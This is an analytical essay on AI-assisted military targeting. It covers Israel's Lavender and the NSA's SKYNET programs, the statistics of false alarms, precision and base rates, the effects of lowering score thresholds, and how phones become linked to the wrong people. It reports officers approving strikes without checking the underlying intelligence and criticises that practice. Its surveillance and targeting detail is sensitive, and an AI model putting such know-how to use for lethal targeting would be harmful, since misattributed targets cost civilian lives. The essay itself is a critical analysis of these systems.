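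The multiplication raises every score by the same factor, so an army can skip it if it only wants a ranking. To know how likely it is to be wrong, the army has to multiply, which requires an estimate of how many militants there are in total. If it thinks that the town has 200, it will conclude that it knows only one in ten of them, multiply by ten, and give the phone-changers an 80 per cent chance of being militants, which is twice the true figure.

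The calculation also assumes that the known militants are typical of the unknown ones. Suppose instead that the 20 known militants are commanders, who are more careful, and that 18 of them change phones. The town is otherwise the same, with 60 phone-changing militants in all. The program now gives phone-changers a 60 per cent chance of being militants, when the true figure is still 40, and gives everyone else about 1 per cent, when the true figure is nearly 5. It therefore underestimates the chance that ordinary fighters who keep one phone are militants, and overestimates it for civilians who change phones. Something like this may well have happened in Gaza. If Israel had not been tracking junior fighters, its examples were probably weighted towards senior ones, even though it wanted Lavender to find the junior ones.

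Human Rights Watch bases its view that Lavender uses this method on the lecture, in which the head of the AI centre described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that learned in this way. It believes the tool was either Lavender or another program with the same underlying technology. The lecturer and the officers Abraham interviewed describe the same procedure, in which the program learns the features of known militants and rates other people by how closely they resemble them. But Abraham also writes that the army developed Lavender to create human targets in the current war, whereas the lecturer's program was in use by May 2021. Lavender could be that program, a later version of it or a related program.

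Human Rights Watch also objects that the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork", because so many of the data points are unconfirmed. This goes too far as a criticism of the method, because although the scores are guesses, an army can test them by investigating a sample of the people who score highly. The officers described a more specific fault in the examples Lavender learned from.

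### How loose labels spread

One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the military data science team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. He said the training data included civil defence workers, who do rescue work, and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. This is one person's testimony, but he was in a position to know.

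Such labels also affect people who were not labelled. In the same invented town, 50 people receive a burst of short calls within minutes of any explosion. Thirty are rescue workers, and the other 20 are ambulance drivers, nurses and electricians. None of the 50 is a militant or changes phones often. If the army's list contains only militants, the burst of calls does not count against anyone. But if the army adds ten of the rescue workers to its list, 20 per cent of the people with this calling pattern are labelled as known militants, compared with 8 per cent of those who change phones often. The program will then rank the other 40, half of whom don't belong to the rescue service, above everyone in town who changes phones often, including the 48 real militants it has yet to find.

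Abraham's source made much the same argument. He said that even someone who thought these workers deserved to die should expect the program to pick out more civilians by mistake, because it had learned to treat "a civilian communication profile" as suspicious.

This explanation fits only some of the people who, according to the officers, were wrongly flagged by Lavender. They included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, residents who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a device that had once belonged to a militant. Abraham describes all of them as people whose communication patterns resembled a militant's, but flagging a police officer or a militant's relative is a classification error, while flagging someone because of a shared name or a second-hand device is an attribution error, which better training labels would not have prevented.

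Loose labels may explain why Lavender flagged police and rescue workers, but B. blamed a lower threshold. He said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to flag civil defence staff and police, who "help the Hamas government" but "don't really endanger soldiers". The two explanations are compatible, since a program trained on data from rescue workers will give other rescue workers fairly high scores, and a lower threshold will then cause it to flag them.

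Both depend on who counts as a member, a question no program can settle. One officer asked whether the term covered someone who helped Hamas without drawing a salary, or someone who had left. The military's written procedure is narrower than the labels Abraham's source described. According to the IDF, it allows attacks on members of an organised armed group, "like Hamas's military wing", and on people who directly participate in hostilities. A job in a ministry or a rescue service does not meet either condition.

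### New phones and new homes in wartime

If Lavender did use the signs in Sariel's book, the war would have made two of them, changes of address and changes of phone, less reliable. On 13 October 2023 the army ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza within 24 hours. By September 2024, Human Rights Watch reported, virtually all of Gaza's residents had been displaced and over 60 per cent of homes had been destroyed or severely damaged. A change of address therefore indicated very little about a person. People also lose, break and borrow phones, and one officer told Abraham that in war Palestinians "change phones all the time".

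Suppose that war leads 90 of the invented town's 100 militants and 720 of its 900 civilians to change phones. Militants then make up 11 per cent of the 810 people who changed phones and 10 per cent of the whole town, so changing phones is almost worthless as a sign that someone is a militant. An army that still used its peacetime estimate would give each of the 810 a 40 per cent chance of being a militant. It would expect 324 militants among them, although the whole town has only 100.

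It is not known whether the army made this mistake. It could have avoided it by retraining the program on wartime data, which would have required new examples of militants, or by calculating scores only from records that predated the evacuation, which would gradually have gone out of date. Either remedy would have required someone to notice the problem while superiors were demanding more targets.

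### The sample and the approval

At first, the officers said, Lavender was only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected, and found that it had correctly identified their affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then approved its sweeping use. From that point, Abraham's sources said, they had to treat Lavender's classification of someone as a junior militant much like an order, and did not have to check the reason for it or look at the underlying intelligence. The remaining check was to make sure that the target was a man, which B. said took about 20 seconds.

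Checking a random sample by hand was sound, and it is more than the SKYNET slides report for their untasked phones. But the result covers only people Lavender had already marked, and "affiliation with Hamas" is a looser test than membership of its military wing.

Some of the officers defended the decision. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and that everyone there, himself included, had lost people on 7 October. Another argued that it was worth an intelligence officer's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant, and that the army had to accept the program's margin of error. B.'s point about grief and anger is serious, because human judgement in those weeks may have been poor. But he compares Lavender only with hurried vetting of the same enormous list, and not with the army's practice in previous wars, when,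 by the officers' own account, it had not bombed junior militants in their homes.

### The military's denial

The military rejects most of this. It told Abraham that it does not use AI to incriminate people, that its systems are "auxiliary tools", and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate. In its reply to the Guardian, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, it also denied having any AI that picks out militants or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", and described what the newspaper was asking about as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources.

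In its longer statement of June 2024, last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that organises and connects information about members of armed groups in Gaza. The IDF says a person's inclusion in the database cannot be the sole basis for identifying them as a target. It says an analyst has to make the identification, an authorised intelligence officer has to approve it, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. The IDF describes a second tool, Habsora ("the Gospel"), as suggesting buildings and other objects for an analyst to investigate. Its description of Lavender mentions no scores or suggestions of that kind.

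Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) presents both accounts and cites the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who say that tools like Lavender are only "a very preliminary" part of the military's targeting process.

Parts of the two accounts can both be true. The military says that Lavender is not a list of *confirmed* operatives, and a list of people who scored above a threshold would fit that description. The IDF's statement also mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers Abraham interviewed described what they did during a few weeks of intense bombing. Armies sometimes depart from their procedures under pressure. But the claim that the army authorised officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence cannot be reconciled with the IDF's statement, because doing so would have suspended the independent examination that the IDF says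 is always mandatory.

The evidence favours Abraham on the narrower question of whether the military uses a system to predict who is a militant. Months before the war, a Unit 8200 commander said in a lecture that his unit ranked people by their likeness to known militants and chose a threshold. That is a prediction of whether someone is a militant, whatever the military calls it. He added that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions", which agrees with the official position on who decides, but his account conflicts with the claim that no such system exists. The military could still be right about Lavender if he was describing something else. It has not clarified this, and it did not answer the detailed questions that Human Rights Watch sent in May 2024.

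### The archive of calls and the language model

Later reporting concerns what Unit 8200 collects and adds little about Lavender itself. In August 2025 the Guardian's *A million calls an hour* described a plan to store vast amounts of intelligence on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Sariel had won support for it from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at a meeting in late 2021. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Cloud Used by Israel's Unit 8200 for Palestinian Surveillance* says that the unit had previously kept the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, and that the cloud allowed it to keep those of millions of people. The Guardian's evidence was better than anonymous testimony alone because, according to TRT World, it included leaked Microsoft documents as well as interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli military intelligence. The documents reportedly mentioned 11,500 terabytes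 of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, though The Decoder says it was unclear whether all of it was Unit 8200's. Microsoft says that Nadella was not told what kind of data the unit meant to store.

The recordings contain what people said as well as the metadata, so in principle they could correct some of the errors above. An analyst who listens to a rescue worker's calls may soon realise what they are about, and a voice may show that a phone has changed hands. But an army that stores millions of calls a day can listen to very few of them, and a recording can help a wrongly flagged person only if someone plays it before the strike.

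In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) said that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. In August it ordered a new review of the Guardian's allegations. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including evidence about storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services.

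Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, reported that the inquiry ended in June 2026, when the company promised tighter human rights controls on its work with national security agencies. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says that the factual findings had not changed since September, and that the company and its outside investigators looked only at Microsoft's own business records, not at the stored content. The inquiry therefore supports the claim that the archive existed but cannot show whether any recording contributed to a strike. The archive may well have survived, since Microsoft cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud.

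The closest reported link between this material and targeting comes from the Associated Press. According to Fortune's summary, the AP found that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate information gathered through mass surveillance, which it could then cross-check with its own AI targeting systems. The report does not identify Lavender as one of those systems.

Unit 8200 has also used intercepted conversations to build a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported this jointly in *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* (2025). According to The Jerusalem Post, the unit trained the model on phone calls and text messages in Palestinian and Lebanese Arabic, and wanted a chatbot that could answer questions about the people it monitors. Such a tool could make a huge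 archive searchable, and an analyst might learn in a minute that a suspect drives an ambulance. It could also misread slang or a joke and give the analyst a fluent summary with no sign of the mistake. The military did not respond when the Guardian asked how Unit 8200 keeps its models from making inaccuracies and biases worse.

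## What the error figures mean

The best-known error figures for the two systems are 0.008 per cent for SKYNET and 10 per cent for Lavender. These are percentages of different groups, so they don't show that Lavender is more than a thousand times worse. The NSA researchers took phones they assumed belonged to innocent people and counted how many their model flagged, which gives a false alarm rate. The Israeli intelligence staff took people Lavender had already flagged and counted how many were not affiliated with Hamas. If 10 per cent were not, Lavender's precision, the share of flagged people it identified correctly, is 90 per cent.

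An approver deciding whether to strike someone on the list needs to know the precision. The false alarm rate matters more to an ordinary resident wondering about the risk of ending up on the list.

Even specialists confuse the false alarm rate with the share of flagged people who are not targets. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, defines the rate of false positives as the rate at which a system wrongly classifies people who are not targets, which is the false alarm rate. But a later example in the article describes a system that is 99 per cent likely to be right about anyone it flags, and gives its rate of false positives as 1 in 100, which is 100 per cent minus the precision. The system also misses half of the real targets. Suppose an army used it in a territory with 2.3 million residents, 48,000 of them militants. It would wrongly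 flag about 240 people if "1 in 100" refers to the people it flags, but about 22,500 if it refers to civilians.

The word "accuracy" can also mislead. Abraham uses it for Lavender's 90 per cent, but in machine learning it normally means the share of all decisions that are correct, including decisions not to flag someone. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021) warns that this measure can make a system that looks for something rare seem better than it is. Its example is a missile alarm, which can be right nearly all the time simply because a base is seldom under attack. In the territory just described, a program that never flagged anyone would be 98 per cent accurate in this sense.

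### Calculating precision

To get from a false alarm rate to precision, one also needs the miss rate and the base rate, which is the share of militants (or couriers) in the population examined. Schneier, in *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*, lists much the same ingredients for judging NSA surveillance by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The formula is:

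Precision = b(1 − m) ÷ [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

Here b is the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. The top of the fraction is the share of the population the system flags correctly. The bottom adds the share it flags wrongly, which gives the total share flagged.

Suppose that 100 phones out of 10,000 belong to couriers, and that a program misses half of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 50 couriers and 99 innocent people, so its precision is 34 per cent. If only 10 of the phones belonged to couriers, the same program would flag five couriers and about 100 innocent people, and its precision would drop to 5 per cent. Its error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second there are far fewer couriers to find and about as many innocent people to flag by mistake.

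### SKYNET's false alarms

The model trained only on known couriers had a false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent, which amounts to 99,000 false alarms among 55 million selectors. Grothoff and Porup published this calculation in 2016. The better model's rate of 0.008 per cent amounts to 4,400 false alarms. Grothoff and Porup give 15,000 because they apply the rate to Pakistan's whole population, but the NSA scored only the 55 million selectors. Both models missed half of the couriers at these rates, so their precision depends on how many couriers there were. Nobody has published that number, so the table uses three possible values.

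| Couriers among 55 million selectors | Couriers found | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 8,800 | 4,400 | 4% | 50% |

If there were 1,000 couriers, about nine out of ten phones flagged by the better model would belong to people who weren't couriers. A flagged phone would have even odds of being a courier's only if there were 8,800 couriers, far more than al-Qaeda's leaders could plausibly have employed.

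These results are less exact than they look because they rest on small counts. A rate of 0.008 per cent means eight phones out of 100,000, and a count that small varies a lot by chance. By the usual statistical standard, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.0035 to 0.016 per cent, or 1,900 to 8,700 false alarms among 55 million selectors. The miss rate is even less certain because it is based on only seven couriers. If the researchers set the threshold so that the middle one of the seven just passed, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 18 to 82 per cent. If there are 1,000 couriers, the favourable ends of both ranges give a precision of about 30 per cent, and the unfavourable ends give 2 per cent. Even these figures assume that the seven were a random sample of couriers and that the model was not trained on the 100,000 innocent phones, and there are reasons to doubt both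 assumptions.

No document shows that the NSA drew up a list of 4,400 or 99,000 phones. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* repeated the larger figure but noted that the US government did not seem to be treating every match as a threat, because its drone strikes in Pakistan had killed 3,994 people since 2004. The researchers looked only at the 500 phones with the highest scores, so their list could contain at most 500 mistakes.

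A list this short leaves out more couriers. In the test, about eight innocent phones in 100,000 outscored the middle courier. That is about 4,400 in 55 million, so a courier like that would rank far below the top 500. Lowering the threshold would catch more couriers, but Patrick Ball told Grothoff and Porup that each additional terrorist found would mean "many thousands" of additional false positives, and that this was why the NSA accepted a 50 per cent miss rate.

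The slides in The Intercept give one kind of precision, "tasked precision at 100", which was 6 per cent for the better model. Tasked phones were not necessarily couriers' phones, so the precision for couriers could be lower or higher.

George Danezis, a security researcher at University College London, told Grothoff and Porup that fewer innocent people would die if the NSA applied the same model only where it already expected many terrorists, for instance among people within two hops of several suspects. Suppose such a group has 10,000 phones, 20 of which belong to couriers. With a false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent and a miss rate of 50 per cent, the model would flag 10 couriers and 18 other people, a precision of 36 per cent.

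Danezis's reasoning is sound, but the slides describe a scan of everyone, and the false alarm rate would probably rise above 0.18 per cent in the smaller group. A suspect's relatives, drivers and business partners are likely to travel and make calls more like a courier than a random Pakistani does. If the model wrongly flagged them ten times as often, its precision would be 5 per cent.

### The same rate in Gaza

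Lavender reportedly misidentified about 10 per cent of the 37,000 people it marked at its peak, or about 3,700 people. Out of 2.3 million residents, that is a false alarm rate of about 0.16 per cent, close to the 0.18 per cent of SKYNET's weaker random forest. Yet about 90 per cent of the people Lavender marked were reportedly identified correctly, while only about 0.5 per cent of the phones SKYNET flagged would have belonged to couriers, assuming there were 1,000 couriers.

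Most of this difference comes from the base rate. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reported that a classified Israeli database named 47,653 people as active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Its sources said the list drew on the groups' internal documents, which the reporters could not verify. If the number is right, about one Gaza resident in 48 was a militant, whereas 1,000 couriers in Pakistan would be one in 55,000 selectors.

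If 33,300 of the 37,000 people were real militants, Lavender had found about 70 per cent of all militants. In the next table, that share and the false alarm rate stay the same, but militants are rarer.

| Militants among 2.3 million residents | Correctly marked | Wrongly marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47,653 | 33,300 | 3,700 | 90% |
| 5,000 | 3,500 | 3,800 | 48% |
| 500 | 350 | 3,800 | 8% |

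If an army adopted such a program because of its 90 per cent accuracy figure in Gaza, then used it in a territory of the same size with 500 militants, more than nine out of ten people the program marked would be misidentified.

This is an illustration, not an estimate of Lavender's performance, because the numbers may not be comparable. Staff checked their sample about two weeks into the war, the peak of 37,000 may reflect a different threshold, and the database figures date from May 2025. Sampling error matters less here than it does for SKYNET. If staff checked 300 people, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points either way, and the number of wrongly marked people would be between roughly 2,400 and 5,000. But as Ish and colleagues point out, a larger sample does not help if the people in it differ from those the system later classifies.

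### After the threshold moves

Lowering the threshold creates that difference. The people it adds to the list have lower scores than those already on it, and if the scores are at all informative, a smaller share of them will be militants. In the invented example below, staff test a program at a threshold of 80 and find a precision of 90 per cent. The army then lowers the threshold twice.

| Threshold | People on the list | Militants among them | Precision of the whole list | Precision among those just added |
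|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20,000 | 18,000 | 90% | – |
| 70 | 37,000 | 26,500 | 72% | 50% |
| 60 | 67,000 | 32,500 | 49% | 20% |

At a threshold of 70, an officer relying on the old test would expect 3,700 mistakes on the list, but there are 10,500. The correct accuracy figure for the whole list, 72 per cent, is still too high for the people the army has just added, half of whom are civilians.

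The Israeli army lowered the threshold on days when it ran short of targets. The senior officer B. told Abraham that "we finished [killing] our targets very quickly". On such a day, the people it attacked would have come mainly from the group it had just added, so the precision for that group may matter most. Ish and colleagues advise intelligence agencies to keep re-evaluating their systems after deployment, because the way people use them changes. It is not known whether the army repeated its check at lower thresholds.

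### What the 90 per cent measured

The staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, although Abraham's article later treats the other 10 per cent as people outside Hamas's military wing. Hamas governed Gaza, so a clerk or a traffic policeman could be affiliated with it without being a fighter or a lawful target. Suppose such people made up a tenth of the 90 per cent that the staff counted as correct. Then only 81 per cent of the people Lavender marked would be members of the military wing, and the number wrongly marked would rise from 3,700 to about 7,000.

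It is also unclear whether the staff checked who was using each phone. For example, the army's records might link a phone to Hasan, a militant, when his brother now carries it. Staff who looked up Hasan's name would find a militant and record a success, but staff who listened to a call might notice the brother's voice and record an error. The 10 per cent includes attribution errors only if the staff checked who was using the phones, for example by listening to calls; otherwise, these errors are additional to it.

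B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes involved phones that targets had passed on. The sample may have caught these mistakes, but he may have been describing the strikes that followed. A check in October could not have caught a phone that changed hands in November. If 5 per cent of the correctly marked people had given up their phones before the army used those phones to locate them, the share of correct targets would drop from 90 to 85.5 per cent. If the clerks and policemen are also counted as errors, it would drop to 77 per cent, and about 8,500 of the 37,000 would be the wrong people.

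Later review could also reduce the errors. Opinio Juris cites the academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan as saying that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers review the recommendations in a "target room". Wolf calls the share of false positives that human reviewers catch the detection rate. At a detection rate of 80 per cent, 740 of 3,700 errors would remain. But if reviewers checked only that the target was a man, as Abraham's sources said, they would catch none of the civilian men wrongly identified as targets.

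### "Statistically it's fine"

One officer who had used Lavender told Abraham that the army treated mistakes "statistically". He said that, because of the scale of the operation, officers who did not know whether the machine was right about someone still knew "that statistically it's fine" and went ahead.

Every method of choosing targets produces errors, and Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why a computer should produce more than people do. If a program is wrong about 10 per cent of targets and exhausted officers are wrong about 20 per cent, relying on the officers to judge the same list would kill more innocent people. B. did not trust grieving soldiers to judge fairly at the time, and said that "the machine did it coldly". He thought the statistical approach held everyone to "a certain norm and standard".

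Later reporting gives B.'s distrust of soldiers some support. +972 Magazine describes a battalion in Rafah that killed about 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as terrorists, although one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed. It also cites a Haaretz investigation, which found that of 200 "terrorists" the army said one division had killed, only 10 could be verified as Hamas operatives. But the army's counts came from combat units after the killings, and the army treated high numbers as success, so they are weak evidence of how well intelligence officers would have vetted targets beforehand. Nobody has published an error rate for officers who vetted Lavender's candidates by hand, so the comparison on which the defence depends is missing. The same pressure for high numbers also affected Lavender, because it influenced the people who set the system's threshold.

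The defence also assumes that the list had to be so long. If officers in an earlier war vetted 50 commanders and were wrong about 20 per cent, they made 10 mistakes. A program with half that error rate makes 3,700 mistakes on a list of 37,000. The army had to choose whether to attack so many people, as well as how to check them.

Another officer said there was no time to check junior militants. That excuse is stronger for soldiers under fire, who may have seconds to decide, than for these strikes. Abraham's sources said that the army usually bombed junior militants at home, at night, and not while they were fighting. Half an hour would often be enough to find out that someone drives an ambulance, and spending that long on each of the 37,000 would have taken 200 analysts, working ten hours a day, a little over nine days. That is a serious burden in wartime, but hardly an impossible one for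 a large intelligence service.

A single error could also kill many people. Two of the sources said that in the first weeks officers were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, on the premise that the militant was in the house. If Lavender was wrong, the strike might kill a whole family for no military gain, and this would be only one mistake in the 10 per cent figure.

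Even a reliable average does not justify an attack on a particular person. Suppose soldiers know that nine of the ten men in a building are fighters and one is a cook, and that they could identify the cook by listening to the men's phones for an hour. A 90 per cent chance of being a fighter is a fair estimate for each man only while the soldiers know nothing else about him. That estimate does not justify attacking without listening first, and the cook could fairly object to being killed for standing near nine other men.

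The army could also see differences among the people on Lavender's list. Someone just above the threshold was probably less likely to be a militant than the average person on the list, so a strike on that person might not be fine even statistically. Ball told Grothoff and Porup something similar about SKYNET, that a score anywhere near a threshold falls well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Armies do not have to meet that standard, which applies in criminal courts. Wolf asks what probability would be enough but gives no number. Human Rights Watch objects to rating everyone, because doing so creates presumptions about who is a military target, whereas the laws of war presume that people are civilians.

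Armies have always acted on incomplete information, as a commander might point out, and an average can be a reasonable basis for a decision when there is nothing better. The officers, however, described a rule that let them bomb a person without looking at the intelligence the army already held on that person.

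## How a phone comes to stand for the wrong person

According to B., the senior officer who used Lavender, most of its mistakes began when a target gave away a phone. He told Abraham that the new user might be "his son, his older brother, or just a random man", and that the army would then bomb that person at home with his family. "This happened often," he said. In these cases the army may have been right that the original user was a militant, but it was wrong about who had the phone now.

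Analysts may tie a phone to the wrong person from the outset, or to the right person, who later sells, lends or loses it. Even if the phone still belongs to the target, the target may have left it at home and gone out. The file then correctly identifies the phone's owner, but a missile aimed at the phone hits the home while the target is elsewhere.

### Links that were never right

In 2015 The Intercept published secret US documents on drone strikes. Privacy SOS, a civil liberties website, quotes The Intercept's source as calling it "stunning" how often analysts attributed selectors, such as phone numbers, to the wrong people. The source said analysts might pursue a "really hot target" for months or years before discovering that they had been following "his mother's phone the whole time".

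Analysts could mistake a relative's phone for a suspect's when they identify the user of an unregistered phone by matching its calls to the suspect's associates. Suppose they know of 20 people the suspect talks to. His own phone has been in contact with 15 of them, his mother's with 12 and a stranger's with none. The test barely distinguishes between members of the family, but if the analysts have found only the mother's phone, its 12 matches look conclusive because no stranger's phone would come close. Her phone is also in the family home every night, as the suspect's would be, and he may sometimes borrow it.

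Registration can cause the same kind of mistake. A father who buys three SIM cards for his household becomes the registered subscriber for all three. If one of his sons joins an armed group, the operator's records will list the son's calls and movements under the father's name. An analyst might notice the error if the three phones are in different towns at the same time, but not if the other two rarely leave the house.

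Analysts can also confuse two people who have never shared a phone. According to Abraham's sources, Lavender sometimes flagged residents of Gaza who had the same name and nickname as a militant. If one in 10,000 men and boys in Gaza had a particular combination of name and nickname, more than 100 would share it. The IMSI, the IMEI and the phone number may all be accurate in such a case, because the error comes from using a name to link one man to another's history.

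Every handset should have its own identifying number, called an IMEI, but someone with the right software can copy one handset's IMEI to another. An analyst who followed the copied number would merge two strangers' calls into one record. The analyst could still tell the phones apart by their SIM cards, and the record would show impossible journeys if both phones were on at once in distant cities. But an analyst used to seeing suspects change SIM cards might not think to look for either sign.

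### A resold handset and a second-hand SIM card

A correct link between a phone and a person can later become wrong, as in the earlier example of Adam, Basil and Clara. Suppose Adam is a fighter, and an intelligence agency has correctly tied the handset H1 and the SIM card S1 to him. Basil then buys the handset and Clara gets the SIM card, though neither has anything to do with Adam's group.

Basil puts his own SIM card in the handset. His subscription and phone number are new to the agency, and only the IMEI connects him with Adam. An agency that follows H1 has a single record of Adam's meetings with his commander followed by Basil's trips to work. The contacts change abruptly in May because Adam's friends do not have Basil's number.

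Clara puts Adam's old SIM card in her own handset. The IMSI and phone number are linked to Adam's history, but the IMEI is new. She is worse off than Basil in one respect, because anyone who still has the old number will ring her instead of Adam. If the commander calls and she tells him he has the wrong number, the call detail record shows a 15-second conversation between a known commander and a phone already on file as a fighter's. That call adds to the evidence against Adam already linked to the SIM card.

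| What changes hands | Identifiers that carry the old user's history | What is different afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The handset alone | IMEI | SIM card, phone number and most contacts |
| The SIM card alone | IMSI and phone number | Handset and some contacts |
| The handset with the SIM card still in it | IMEI, IMSI and phone number | Only the way the phone is used |
| A disused number that the operator issues to a new customer | Phone number | SIM card, handset and most contacts |

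The change in the third row, the one B. described, is the hardest to detect. When a man hands his working phone to his brother, no identifier changes. The brother knows many of the same people and may live at the same address, so even the pattern of calls might look much the same.

Selling only the handset at least leaves a trace, because a different SIM card appears in it, but the trace is ambiguous. H1 received a new SIM card in March, when Adam replaced his own, and again in May, when Basil bought the handset. The two events look alike in the handset's record, although the user changed only in May. An analyst who believes that the user is a fighter trying to avoid surveillance can easily explain both as attempts to do so.

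Rules like SKYNET's treat frequent swapping as suspicious. The sale to Basil therefore counts against the user of H1 just when Adam's history stops being evidence about that user. If the handset passes through four owners in a year, each with a separate SIM card, its record will resemble that of one very cautious person. Basil could not easily escape suspicion by getting rid of the phone, because that would be another swap.

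Swapping SIM cards is still some evidence of evasion, because people who are hiding do it deliberately. But a new SIM card is also a reason to doubt that the phone has the same user, and analysts who treat it as a sign of hiding are assuming that it does.

### The drone operator's account

The fullest description of these problems from inside the US system comes from a former drone operator who spoke anonymously to The Intercept (2014). He had worked with the NSA and belonged to the High Value Targeting task force of Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which runs the US military's most secret raids and strikes.

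He said that some targets had as many as 16 SIM cards tied to their identity in the task force's system. The longer the list, the more likely it is to contain an error. If each of 16 links independently had a 95 per cent chance of being right, there would be a 56 per cent chance that at least one SIM card belonged to somebody else, perhaps a cousin or the next customer of a phone shop.

Some Taliban leaders exchanged SIM cards on purpose. The operator said that at meetings they would take the cards out, "put them in a bag, mix them up", and each leave with a different one. If ten men drew cards at random, on average only one would go home with his own. If the men kept the same handsets, an agency that knew the IMEIs could in principle work out who had which card.

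An exchange of SIM cards among fighters is less dangerous to civilians than a sale in a market, because whoever ends up with the commander's card is probably a fighter too. But the exchange can still distort the decision to attack. The Israeli army's limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant did not apply to senior ones, and Abraham's sources said that the army several times authorised more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander. If a commander's SIM card is in a junior fighter's phone, an army with such a policy might kill 100 bystanders to reach someone for whom it would never have authorised that many deaths.

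The operator said that other targets did not know anyone was tracking them and lent their phones, with the SIM card inside, to friends, spouses and children. The NSA unit that tracked phones sometimes helped with strikes without knowing whether the person holding the phone was the target. After a strike or a night raid, he said, "you know that phone is there", "but we don't know who's behind it, who's holding it." He described the method as "targeting a cell phone" in the hope that the person at the other end was "the bad guy".

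According to The Intercept, he was adamant that the method had removed terrorists and networks that helped to plant bombs against US forces in Afghanistan, and equally sure that it had "absolutely" killed innocent people. An NSA document quoted in the same article credits phone location with "untold numbers of enemy killed and captured" in Afghanistan and with saving the lives of US and allied troops. None of these statements gives an error rate. They are compatible, because a method that finds the right person four times out of five would still have many successes.

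The operator's testimony deserves to be taken seriously because he described specific practices he was in a position to know about, and because he credited the method with successes that someone simply opposed to it might have left out. But he was one anonymous source, and his account is only partly corroborated. The NSA documents confirm the technology for locating phones, but The Intercept quotes none confirming that the wrong person was killed because of a borrowed phone. Brandon Bryant, a former Air Force sensor operator who spoke on the record, agreed that targets had learned to discard SIM cards or move them to new handsets. He also said that crews like his had little idea where their intelligence came from, so he could not confirm how the NSA had linked any phone to a person.

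A Just Security response to the article stressed that the NSA's work on phones also included identifying a suspect's voice, associates, commander and subordinates, whereas some readers had taken the article to mean that the US killed people on the strength of call records alone. The operator likewise described a "matrix" that combined the sound of a person's voice with the person's friends and superiors, and added that it was "not always correct". A voice is much better evidence than a SIM card of who is using a phone, but only while the person is speaking. An analyst may correctly recognise a commander's voice on Monday, but the commander's son may have the phone by Thursday.

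Caitlin Hayden, a spokeswoman for the White House's National Security Council, told The Intercept that "our assessments are not based on a single piece of information". She would not say whether the government ever ordered strikes without human intelligence, meaning information from informants or agents. The operator estimated that phone tracking had triggered almost 90 per cent of the operations he worked on in Afghanistan. Both statements could be true, since an operation triggered by phone tracking might also have been based on other evidence.

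He thought that mistakes were more likely in Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan, where the US had fewer people on the ground. The Intercept's *Firing Blind*, based on a secret Pentagon study of missions in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, partly supports him. It says that the military relied too heavily there on intercepts from computers and phones, and that limits on surveillance flights reduced the quality of those intercepts.

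Delay makes the link between a phone and a person more likely to lapse. The operator said that getting from gathering intelligence to carrying out a strike in Yemen could take 18 months or longer, and that the president's authorisation remained valid for 60 days before it needed review. If 2 per cent of phones changed hands each month, about 4 per cent of the links would lapse during a 60-day authorisation and about 30 per cent over 18 months. Analysts who monitored the phones throughout would notice some of these changes, but they would be least likely to notice when a phone passed between members of a family.

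### How common sharing is

These errors would be rare if nearly everyone had one phone and never lent it. The best recent figures for Pakistan come from the GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, which surveyed 14 countries in late 2025, with around 1,000 adults in most of them. *Pakistan's mobile internet gender gap falls to 8%* (Hussain, 2026) reports that 93 per cent of Pakistani men and 68 per cent of women owned a mobile phone. Among mobile internet users, 28 per cent of women and 4 per cent of men had no internet-enabled phone of their own.

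In Pakistan, 53 per cent of women used mobile internet, and about 15 per cent of all adult women used it without owning an internet-enabled phone. GSMA's *Digital Pakistan 2030* (2026) notes that these women often rely on someone else's device, and Business Recorder reports that many of them borrow it from a male relative. The phones they borrow will often be in a man's name, and the record of such a phone mixes the habits of at least two people.

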